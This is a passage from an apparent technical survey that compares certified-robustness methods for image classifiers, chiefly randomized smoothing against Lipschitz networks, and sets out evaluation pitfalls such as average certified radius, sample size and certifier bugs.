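Part of the shortfall at 8/255 may come from training for the wrong norm. Lai and colleagues attacked BRONet, their ℓ2 Lipschitz network, with ℓ∞ perturbations. It classified 68.8% of images correctly at 2/255, about the same as AD-CERT under attack, but only 21.0% at 8/255. No certification method could therefore prove more than 21.0% for that network at 8/255, whereas IBP training gives a proven 35.3%. Smoothed classifiers trained with heavy noise may do better, since BRONet's usual ℓ2 radii are far below 1.74.

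On ImageNet, the order reverses at a small budget, and smoothing certifies more pictures than interval-based training. To cover an ℓ∞ change of 1/255 at the usual resolution, smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.52. At radius 2, CAT-RS certifies 27% of a 500-picture sample and the Gaussian-noise baseline certifies 19%. De Palma's CC-Dist certifies 14.1% at 1/255 on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The smaller pictures are harder to recognise and the networks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that interval-based training has scaling problems of its own. At 8/255, smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, far beyond the sampling ceiling at σ = 1.

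## What does an evaluation at large radii measure, and how can it mislead?

Certified accuracy at the same radius on the same dataset can measure different things in two papers. It depends on the network, but also on which test images were chosen, the certification settings and whether the program computed the radii correctly. These other factors matter most at large radii, where few images are certified.

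### A complete protocol

For a smoothed classifier, a full report includes:

- the test pictures, and how the researchers chose them if they used a subset
- the noise level σ in training and in certification
- the number of votes per picture
- the allowed error per certificate
- the treatment of abstentions
- certified accuracy at a range of radii, starting from 0

Hu and colleagues note that the cost of certification has confined most evaluations of smoothing to at most 1,000 pictures.

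An abstention should count as an error at every radius. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 pictures correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstains on 15. Its accuracy is 60% if abstentions count as errors, but 71% if they are left out. The clean accuracy reported should also be the smoothed classifier's, because the certificate doesn't apply to the base classifier.

Lipschitz and interval methods don't use votes or a noise level, so reports of their results should instead describe how the program bounds the network, which number format it uses and, if a verifier splits the problem into cases, the time limit for each image.

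### A different model for each radius

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet versions of LipNeXt for radii of 36/255 and 1, using largest training radii of about 0.21 and 1.5, respectively. The table gives percentages for the two-billion-parameter networks.

| Trained for radius | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported |
| 1 | 41.0 | not reported | 22.4 |

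A summary that gives 57.0% clean accuracy, 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 22.4% at radius 1 would describe neither network, because the first two figures come from the first network and the third comes from the second. Choosing the second network for its certificates at radius 1 means accepting 41.0% clean accuracy, 16 points less than the first. Certified accuracy can't rise with the radius, so the second network's certified accuracy at 36/255 is between 22.4% and 41.0%.

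Papers on randomized smoothing create the same problem when they plot the best result across several noise levels at each radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists CIFAR-10 results for CAT-RS at three noise levels, in percent.

| CAT-RS | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
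| σ = 0.5 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 |
| Best of the three | 76.3 | 58.8 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 |

The last row's 76.3% clean accuracy and 19.3% certified accuracy at radius 2 come from different networks, though the row can be misread as describing one classifier. The network that certifies 19.3% has only 43.2% clean accuracy. The area under the best-of-three curve is about 1.05, but no single network in the table has an average certified radius (ACR) above 0.815.

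Running all three classifiers and returning the answer with the largest radius doesn't solve this, because each certificate guarantees only that its own classifier keeps its prediction. After a small perturbation, a different classifier may have the largest radius and return a different class. Sun and colleagues note that methods that vary σ between inputs have often lost their guarantee, though some recent ones are sound.

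They nevertheless recommend the best-of-all-σ curve when the certification settings are fixed. It reasonably measures how well a method can do if the designer knows the required radius in advance. Research on interval training likewise trains separate networks for 2/255 and 8/255. The curve misleads only when readers take it for the results of one classifier, so each point needs to include the clean accuracy of the network that produced it.

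### The constant classifier

ACR avoids the choice of radius by averaging over all radii, but a useless classifier can score well on it. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every input the same label is right on 10% of pictures. All its votes agree, so each of those pictures gets the largest radius that sampling allows, which is 3.81σ with 100,000 votes. Its ACR is therefore 0.38 at σ = 1 and 0.88 at σ = 2.3. The second figure is higher than the best ACR in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, which is 0.844 at σ = 1.

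They prove a general version. With K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the test set, so a constant classifier that predicts it has an ACR of at least

(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

where N is the number of votes and α is the allowed error. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and its Φ⁻¹ grows without limit. Enough votes can therefore push the ACR above any chosen value. (The paper's formula for the required N has its fraction upside down, but the theorem holds.)

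At a fixed noise level, this growth is too slow to matter in practice. The constant classifier would need more than 10¹⁷ votes per picture to reach an ACR of 0.844 at σ = 1. Comparisons between noise levels are more likely to mislead, because the constant classifier's ACR rises in proportion to σ.

The constant classifier also provides a minimum standard for certified accuracy. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 pictures per class, so a constant classifier certifies 10% of it at every radius below the sampling ceiling. At σ = 1, Sun and colleagues' Gaussian-noise baseline certifies 9.2% at radius 1.75 and 2.3% at radius 2.5, both lower than the constant classifier's 10%.

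Changing the number of votes can even reverse a ranking by ACR. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on two equally common classes at σ = 1. One always predicts the same class. The other correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every picture, so its majority vote is always right. The last row of the table extends their example to the usual 100,000 votes.

| Votes per picture | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% of votes correct |
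|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The differences at 100 and 200 votes are tiny, but at 100,000 votes the constant classifier, which is right on half the pictures, has an ACR 50% higher than the classifier that is right on all of them. The constant classifier is better at radius 2, where it certifies half the pictures and the other certifies none. Below radius 1.26 it is much worse, and the average doesn't distinguish these cases.

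### Does ACR favour easy pictures?

Improvements on easy pictures raise ACR most, because the radius grows fastest when the vote share p is close to 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, and improvements that leave p below one half add nothing.

Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a high ACR follow this incentive, leaving more pictures with vote shares near 1 than Gaussian-noise training does, but also more near 0. The researchers then measured the average length of the loss gradient, a rough guide to how strongly a picture influences training. At σ = 0.5 under Gaussian training, the average gradient for pictures with vote shares above one half was 0.45 times as long as for the rest. The ratio was 0.78 for consistency regularisation, about 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

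They also used a stronger baseline than earlier papers. The original baseline trains on one noisy copy of each image, but theirs trains on four, as newer methods usually do. At σ = 0.5, this raises the baseline's ACR from 0.525 to 0.562 and its clean accuracy from 65.7% to 68.7%. It also removes MACER's apparent gain in clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, where the stronger baseline reaches 81.3% and MACER 78.7%.

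ACR can't be the only reason that training neglects hard pictures, because SmoothAdv shows the same pattern and dates from 2019, a year before ACR first appeared in an evaluation. Any method designed for large radii has to push vote shares close to 1, whichever metric its designers use.

To find out whether a focus on easy pictures is enough to raise ACR, Sun and colleagues changed Gaussian training in three ways:

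1. Part of the way through training, they discarded every picture with a vote share below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ.
2. Every ten epochs, they estimated each remaining picture's radius from 16 noisy copies, then showed pictures with larger radii more often.
3. They attacked each noise vector while keeping its length fixed, to find noise that the network misclassifies.

At σ = 1, the first step removed 42% of the training set. All figures below except the ACR are percentages.

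| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, four copies | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Focus on easy pictures | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

The modified training had the highest ACR at all three noise levels, though its lead over CAT-RS was at most 0.003 at σ = 0.25 and 0.5. Three repeat runs at σ = 0.25 averaged 0.561, just below CAT-RS's 0.562, so only the lead at σ = 1 is convincing. On ImageNet, the method's improvement over the Gaussian baseline was 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's.

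A record ACR therefore doesn't require training on hard pictures, but leaving them out doesn't always harm the classifier. At σ = 0.5, discarding alone removed a fifth of the training pictures, and clean accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 68.7% for the four-copy baseline. Certified accuracy was higher at every nonzero radius tested, for example 49.5% instead of 45.7% at radius 0.5. At σ = 1, however, discarding lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points. The bias that Sun and colleagues describe is real, but part of the rise in ACR comes from improvements that any user would want.

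### The proposed replacement

Sun and colleagues suggest publishing the distribution of vote shares, measured with many votes, such as 100,000. For every p from 0.5 to 1, this distribution gives the proportion of test pictures whose true class receives at least a fraction p of the votes. One classifier counts as better than another only if this proportion is larger at every p.

Anyone can then calculate certified accuracy for a smaller number of votes without running the network again. At σ = 1, a radius of 0.5 requires a true vote share of 0.69. With 100 votes and an allowed error of 1%, the measured share must be at least about 0.81 to certify that radius. Sun and colleagues' network reaches 0.81 on 31.6% of pictures, so that is its expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% under the usual settings.

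For one noise level and one set of certification settings, this distribution of vote shares contains the same information as the certified accuracy curve, because each vote share corresponds to one radius. Unlike the curve, it also works for other numbers of votes. It isn't suited to comparing noise levels, since a vote share of 84% corresponds to a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25 but a radius of 1 at σ = 1.

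The stricter rule also often produces no winner. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' network has the highest ACR but is the worst of seven at vote shares below 0.75. Having no winner seems preferable to a ranking that depends on how one weighs small radii against large ones.

### Statistical error

Smoothing usually allows each certificate a 0.1% chance of error, so on average up to ten in 10,000 certified radii may be too large. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, who introduced GloRo in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), argue that such failures may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems. Hu and colleagues say that these failures make smoothing unsuitable where security is critical.

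Such failures barely affect published averages. A user who needs all 10,000 certificates to hold at once with 99.9% probability can lower the allowed error probability to one in ten million per image, which reduces the certified radii only slightly.

The choice of test pictures usually adds more uncertainty. The next table gives approximate 95% margins for a random sample.

| Certified accuracy | 500 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
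|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±4.4 points | ±1.0 points |
| 20% | ±3.5 points | ±0.8 points |
| 5% | ±1.9 points | ±0.4 points |

Certified accuracy is lower at large radii, so the margin of error shrinks in percentage points but grows relative to the result. With 500 images, the margin is 9% of the result when certified accuracy is 50%, and 38% when it is 5%. On ImageNet at σ = 1 and radius 3.5, CAT-RS certifies 17.0% of images and consistency regularisation certifies 14.2%, a difference of 14 images.

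Testing both methods on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they differ matter. A lead of 14 images could mean that the better-scoring method certifies 14 that the other misses and misses none that the other certifies. It could also mean that it certifies 64 that the other misses and misses 50 that the other certifies, which would be much weaker evidence. The two percentages can be the same in both cases, so a paper that compares methods on a small sample should also report how many images both methods certify.

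Accuracy also varies somewhat between training runs. In Sun and colleagues' three runs at σ = 1, the standard deviation was 0.4 points for clean accuracy and 0.2 points for certified accuracy at radius 2.5.

### Errors in the certifier

Deterministic certificates have no failure probability if the program computing them is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published GloRo certifier.

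To exploit the first flaw, they trained an ordinary MNIST network, with no protection against attacks, to 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The two changes cancel, so the network's predictions and the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants stay essentially the same. But a bug made the certifier compute constants far too small, and it reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy at that radius was at most about 13%.

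The second flaw was that the program certified an input at any radius if all its class scores were equal. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its input margin is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent. The third flaw was that, for a network with tiny weights, rounding could make the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero, which makes every radius seem safe.

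All three flaws matter mainly when someone chooses the weights or inputs to deceive the certifier. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier and proved its code correct with Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. On a normally trained MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of predictions at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original program. On CIFAR-10, it gave 35.95% certified accuracy at radius 0.141, 0.22 percentage points less than the original. The flaws therefore cast little doubt on results for honestly trained networks, but they would matter a great deal to someone who relies on the certifier to check a downloaded network.

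### Why power iteration underestimates

The GloRo certifier's method also had a weakness, because it could underestimate each layer's Lipschitz constant. It estimated the constant by power iteration, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where M is the layer's weight matrix. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the stretch factor ‖Mv‖₂/‖v‖₂, which approaches the true constant from below because M cannot stretch any vector by more than that constant.

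A matrix that doubles the first of two values and leaves the second unchanged has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration estimates this constant as 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 because the vector never gains a component in the direction that the matrix doubles. A random start makes this unlikely, but stopping early always risks an underestimate. If a program underestimates the constant of each of ten layers by 2%, the product of the constants is 18% too small and the certified radius is 22% too large.

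Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the constant. After n steps, the method takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the current matrix's constant, and then takes n more square roots to undo the squaring. For the same example, the result is 2.24 before the first step, 2.03 after one step and 2.001 after two. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but never too large.

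### Rounding in the network

Even a perfect certifier's proof may not hold for the network in use, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding can invalidate the certificates of the Dafny program. For normally trained networks in float32, a standard format with 24 significant binary digits, he found false certificates only at radii from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. He found none with his attacks at the usual radii.

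Murray then changed the weights to make rounding errors larger. In the MNIST network, he added 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 1/16 apart, so rounding distorts the small differences that determine the class. The network still had 98.33% clean accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at radius 0.3. Murray found successful attacks on 24 of the approved pictures. Similar changes to the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks gave 204 and 370 false certificates.

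A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's method instead bounds the rounding error separately. It certifies a radius r if, for every rival class,

score lead − L·r − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead in exact arithmetic, E₁ bounds its rounding error at the picture and E₂ bounds it at every input within r. It rejected all the false certificates he had found.

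The next table gives the effect on certified accuracy for normally trained networks, in percent. The last column uses measurements from a run in float64, a more precise format, to tighten the error bounds.

| Dataset and radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
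| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The large drop on CIFAR-10 comes more from cautious error bounds than from actual failures. These bounds grow with the length of the input vector, which for CIFAR-10 is about 200 times the certified radius. A handwriting network with the same architecture lost less than one point, and its input vectors were only about 35 times as long as the radius.

Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier is unverified Python code. The certifier also covers only fully connected ReLU networks, much smaller than LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. If a network also ran in bfloat16, Murray's bounds would be useless for any layer with 256 or more inputs, and LipNeXt's layers have thousands.

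### What to check in a reported result

- **Model:** Do the clean and certified accuracies belong to the same network, at the same noise level?
- **Sample:** How many pictures did the researchers test, and how many reached the radius in question?
- **Floor:** Is certified accuracy higher than a constant classifier would achieve?
- **Curve:** Does a claimed improvement hold at every radius, or only in the ACR?
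- **Baseline:** Did the older method get as much data and as many noisy copies as the new one?
- **Votes:** Are the number of votes and the allowed error the same for both methods, and is the radius below the sampling ceiling?
- **Computation:** For a deterministic certificate, did the program bound the final network's Lipschitz constant from above, and in which number format does the network run?

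## Which methods certify more than randomised smoothing at the same radius?

On ImageNet, no Lipschitz-bounded network certifies more than randomised smoothing. At radius 1, smoothing's certified accuracy is 15 to 30 percentage points higher than that of LipNeXt, the largest of these networks. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt probably certifies more at radius 36/255, but smoothing is ahead at radius 108/255. Smoothing needs 10,000 to 100,000 passes through a network per certificate, whereas a Lipschitz network needs one.

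The highest smoothing results on ImageNet come from a method that doesn't train the decision boundary at all.

### Smoothing with a denoiser

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including one made of two networks in sequence. In denoised smoothing, the first network removes the noise from each copy of the image and the second labels the result. The second can be an ordinary classifier that was never trained on noisy images.

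In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, so they are trained to estimate a clean picture from a noisy one at many noise levels. Their inputs have the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε, where x is the clean picture, ε is standard Gaussian noise and a is between 0 and 1. Smoothing produces x + σε, which takes this form when multiplied by √a if (1 − a)/a = σ². Diffusion models usually use pixel values from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, which doubles the noise, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1 and a is 0.5.

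Carlini and colleagues denoise in a single step, so each vote takes one pass through each network. DensePure, also from 2022, denoises each noisy copy in many steps, repeats this with different random numbers and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels, which requires many more passes per copy.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for the single-step method with 10,000 votes per picture. The denoiser has 50 million parameters and the classifier 87 million on CIFAR-10, compared with 552 million and 305 million on ImageNet. Both classifiers were first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so this method uses far more data than the smoothed classifiers in earlier sections.

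### CIFAR-10

Papers on smoothing and on Lipschitz networks report certified accuracy at different radii, but a model's certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. So LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 108/255 (0.42) is an upper bound on its accuracy at 0.5, and a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at 0.5 is a lower bound on its accuracy at 108/255. The table marks these bounds with ≤ and ≥, and gives accuracies in percent.

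| CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Extra pictures | Passes | Clean | 108/255 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 | 1.7M | none | 100,000 | 76.6 | ≥ 42.2 | 42.2 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 1.7M | none | 100,000 | 65.7 | ≥ 42.8 | 42.8 | 22.0 |
| CAT-RS, σ = 0.25 | 1.7M | none | 100,000 | 76.3 | ≥ 58.8 | 58.8 | 0 |
| CAT-RS, σ = 0.5 | 1.7M | none | 100,000 | 62.3 | ≥ 50.5 | 50.5 | 38.5 |
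| Denoiser, σ = 0.25 | 137M | pretraining | 10,000 | 86.6 | ≥ 57.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 137M | pretraining | 10,000 | 73.5 | ≥ 49.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | none | 1 | 81.5 | 45.9 | ≤ 45.9 | ≤ 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | generated | 1 | 92.7 | 55.8 | ≤ 55.8 | ≤ 55.8 |

At radii of both 108/255 and 0.5, CAT-RS beats the larger LipNeXt by at least 3 points of certified accuracy, using a network about 300 times smaller and no extra images. It beats the LipNeXt trained without generated images by at least 12.9 points. But LipNeXt has much higher clean accuracy, at 92.7% for the larger network against 76.3% for CAT-RS. The denoiser's clean accuracy is between these two, and it certifies at least 1.2 points more than LipNeXt at 108/255.

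At a radius of 36/255, the larger LipNeXt certifies 81.7%. CAT-RS at σ = 0.25 can't match that, because it classifies only 76.3% correctly without any perturbation. The denoiser certifies 86.6% at radius 0 and 57.0% at 0.5, so its value at 36/255 must lie between the two, and linear interpolation gives about 78%. LipNeXt is therefore probably ahead, although a smoothed classifier tuned for such a small radius might match it.

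LipNeXt could in principle certify anything up to 55.8% at radius 1, so the limits don't show whether it beats CAT-RS, which certifies 38.5%. LipNeXt's certified accuracy drops by about 13 points for every 36/255 of extra radius, and extending that trend in a straight line gives roughly 4% at radius 1. The real curve probably flattens before then, but it would have to flatten a great deal to match CAT-RS.

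Lin and colleagues list 74.0% certified accuracy at radius 1 for UCAN (2025), but this result doesn't fit into the table. UCAN is a smoothing method whose noise can differ between input values, and such noise naturally certifies a stretched region instead of a ball. The figure is comparable with the others only if the radius is that of the largest ball inside the region.

### ImageNet at radius 1

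Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt on ImageNet only with other Lipschitz networks. The next table adds smoothing, again with accuracies in percent.

| ImageNet | Parameters | Extra pictures | Passes | Clean | 36/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 26M | none | 100,000 | 57 | ≥ 46 | 37 |
| CAT-RS, σ = 1 | 26M | none | 100,000 | 44 | ≥ 38 | 35 |
| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 857M | pretraining | 10,000 | 74.4 | ≥ 64.4 | 52.4 |
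| LiResNet, trained for 1 | 51M | none | 1 | 18.8 | ≤ 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt, trained for 36/255 | 2B | none | 1 | 57.0 | 41.2 | ≤ 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, trained for 1 | 2B | none | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 22.4 |

At radius 1, the denoiser certifies 30 percentage points more than LipNeXt and has 33 points more clean accuracy. Its pretraining explains part of this lead, but the 2019 Gaussian-noise baseline used no extra data and still leads LipNeXt by about 15 points, with less than a seventieth of the parameters. The baseline was tested on 500 images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points, far too small to explain the gap. The baseline also leads at 36/255, the radius that suits Lipschitz networks best.

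CAT-RS might do better at radius 1 with less noise. Its ImageNet result is for σ = 1, and on CIFAR-10 it certified 7.5 points more at this radius with σ = 0.5 than with σ = 1.

The denoiser's exact lead is less certain. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, ran a similar pipeline at σ = 0.5 and certified 51.6% at radius 0.5, compared with 64.4% in the results above. They certified 48.2% at radius 0.75, so they can't have certified more than that at radius 1. Even so, the LipNeXt for radius 1 classifies less than 48.2% of clean pictures correctly.

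LipNeXt has 8.2 points more certified accuracy and 22.2 points more clean accuracy than LiResNet, but it also has about 40 times as many parameters. To measure the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 400 ImageNet classes. Going from 64 million to one billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and each doubling added 1.6 to 2 points.

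These gains haven't levelled off, but they are small compared with the remaining gap to randomised smoothing. On the full dataset, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4%. At 1.3 points per doubling, matching the Gaussian-noise baseline would take about eleven more doublings, or several trillion parameters. More data or a different loss would probably improve accuracy more efficiently.

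### What boundary training adds and what the denoiser adds

Comparing methods at the same noise level gives a rough separation. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from the Gaussian-noise baseline.

| Setting | Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | CAT-RS | −3.4 | +7.7 | +16.5 | +18.8 | – |
| | Denoiser | +7.8 | +6.7 | +6.6 | +2.9 | – |
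| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | CAT-RS | −3.9 | +3.4 | +8.9 | +11.6 | +12.7 |
| | Denoiser | +0.9 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | CAT-RS | 0 | 0 | +2 | +5 | +8 |
| | Denoiser | +12 | +10 | +4 | +3 | +5 |

Boundary training helps most at large radii, and the denoiser at small ones. This makes sense because a denoiser and a strong classifier make more noisy pictures recognisable, whereas CAT-RS trains on the rare noisy copies that keep a nearly unanimous vote from being unanimous. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the small noise-trained network certifies more than the 137-million-parameter pipeline at every radius from 0.5 up, so the pipeline's size and extra data did not make up for its lack of noise training.

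The denoiser's results used 10,000 votes instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.5 this limit is 1.60, so the denoiser's gain at radius 1.5 is probably understated. The effect at the other radii is small.

The "denoiser" rows also combine three changes: a denoiser, a larger classifier and pretraining. A larger classifier may not help much alone. Lin and colleagues trained ViT-B/16, a transformer with about 86 million parameters, on ImageNet with Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.5 it had 56.5% clean accuracy and 34.6% certified accuracy at radius 1, about the same as the much smaller ResNet-50. The denoiser and the pretraining therefore seem to matter more, but these results don't show how much each contributes.

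Boundary training and denoising should work together, since either kind of base classifier can be trained with losses that reward agreement between noisy copies of an input. But none of the comparisons above tests CAT-RS on top of a diffusion denoiser.

### Choosing the noise for each picture

All the classifiers above use one noise level, σ, for every image, but the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies from image to image. QCRS (2023) searches for the best σ for each image without retraining the network, assuming that the radius rises to a single peak and then falls as σ grows. Its paper reports an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.512 for QCRS alone, 0.518 for MACER alone and 0.715 for the two combined.

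Measured by ACR, choosing the noise helps about as much as training on the radius, and the two gains appear to be additive. But ACR gives most weight to easy images, so these figures don't show how many images gain at any given radius.

They also don't show whether the whole system is robust, because a small perturbation may change the chosen σ, and the certificate covers only the classifier smoothed with the original σ.

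Sun and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives if σ stays constant near the picture. Let R_σ be a radius within which the program always selects the same σ, and let R_c be the usual certified radius at that σ. Then the prediction can't change within

min(R_σ, R_c).

Inside the smaller ball, the program behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed σ, so the standard theorem applies regardless of the value of σ outside the ball.

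Letting σ vary slightly within the ball would work much less well. On CIFAR-10, noise vectors at σ = 0.5 have a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35, while at σ = 0.52 the typical length is 28.8. The two sets of noisy copies barely overlap, so we can infer little about a classifier's votes at one level from its votes at the other. Súkeník and colleagues proved in 2022 that certificates based on such overlap allow σ to vary very little.

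Data-dependent smoothing, which Alfarra and colleagues introduced in 2022, optimises σ for each image. To keep σ constant around a certified image, the method stores a region around it and uses the same σ for any later image in that region. The guarantee is valid, but an image's result can depend on which images came before it. Sun and colleagues also point out that this prevents certifying images in parallel.

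Dual randomised smoothing needs no memory. It uses two smoothed classifiers:

1. The first, called the variance estimator, takes the possible noise levels as its classes and votes on which one to use. Its certificate gives R_σ.
2. The second labels the picture using the selected noise level. Its certificate gives R_c.

Each certificate gets half the allowed error, so the total stays at 0.1%. With 10,000 votes, this lowers the sampling ceiling only from 3.20σ to 3.17σ. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

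To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first measure each training picture's radius at every noise level, using only 100 votes. They turn the radii into soft labels, which penalise the estimator more for choosing a noise level that gives a much smaller radius. If the radii at three levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a label weight of 0.71. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 0.36, because the other levels would do almost as well.

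The ImageNet results below are in percent. Multiscale, an earlier method with per-picture noise, chooses the largest σ that can certify the picture.

| ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Denoiser, σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, same classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
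| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The fine-tuned dual system beats Multiscale at the three middle radii. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the dual system at every radius up to 1.5, without any fine-tuning, and a fixed σ of 1 does better at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser at σ = 0.5 also does better at radius 0.5, certifying 49.5% compared with 45.3% for the fine-tuned dual system. Dual smoothing is useful when one system has to cover the whole range of radii, but it doesn't raise certified accuracy when the required radius is known in advance.

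The second certificate probably causes much of this loss. If the classifier certifies a radius of 1.2 but the estimator certifies only 0.7, the final radius is 0.7. The estimator must also work under noise at least as heavy as the heaviest level it can choose, or the largest radius it can certify from a finite number of samples would limit the result. An image that needs only σ = 0.5 for classification therefore still has to pass the estimator's vote at σ = 1.

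The last two rows isolate the effect of training because they use the same networks and test-time procedure. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images at the selected noise levels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 7.6 points, so training still matters when a large pretrained denoiser is already in place.

### Is a deterministic guarantee worth the difference?

Smoothing certificates can fail, unlike correctly computed Lipschitz certificates, and Hu and colleagues say that making failures rarer would take significantly more noisy copies. Fewer extra copies are needed than this suggests. With 10,000 copies and an allowed error of one in a billion, the largest radius that sampling can certify is still 2.87σ, or 1.43 at σ = 0.5. A user could therefore make failures extremely rare and still certify many pictures at radius 1. Accuracy would fall somewhat, since a picture would need a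 slightly larger majority of votes, but by far less than the 15 to 30 points that separate the two families on ImageNet.

The better argument for Lipschitz networks is that they take less computing time. Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt on two machines with eight H100 graphics cards each, and report a speed equivalent to 17.8 minutes per epoch on one such machine. With about 1.28 million training pictures, that is roughly 7 milliseconds of one card's time per picture. This includes both the forward and backward passes, while certification needs only the forward pass. Lin and colleagues needed 123.5 seconds per picture to smooth an ImageNet transformer with 100,000 votes on an A100, an older card.

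Ordinary smoothing is too slow to certify each input in a system that must answer within a fraction of a second. When the system can wait, smoothing certifies larger radii on more ImageNet images. Its certificates have a small chance of error, but avoiding that chance is rarely a good reason to accept less than half as many certificates.

### Cheaper certificates and what they give up

Some methods reduce certification time without weakening the guarantee. The usual confidence interval is valid only for a number of votes fixed in advance, so a program can't check it repeatedly and stop when the result looks good. A confidence sequence allows early stopping because its bounds are simultaneously valid for every number of votes. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a method using confidence sequences cut certification time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds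 on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius 1 changed by less than half a percentage point.

Three methods from 2026 save more, but they change what the certificate guarantees.

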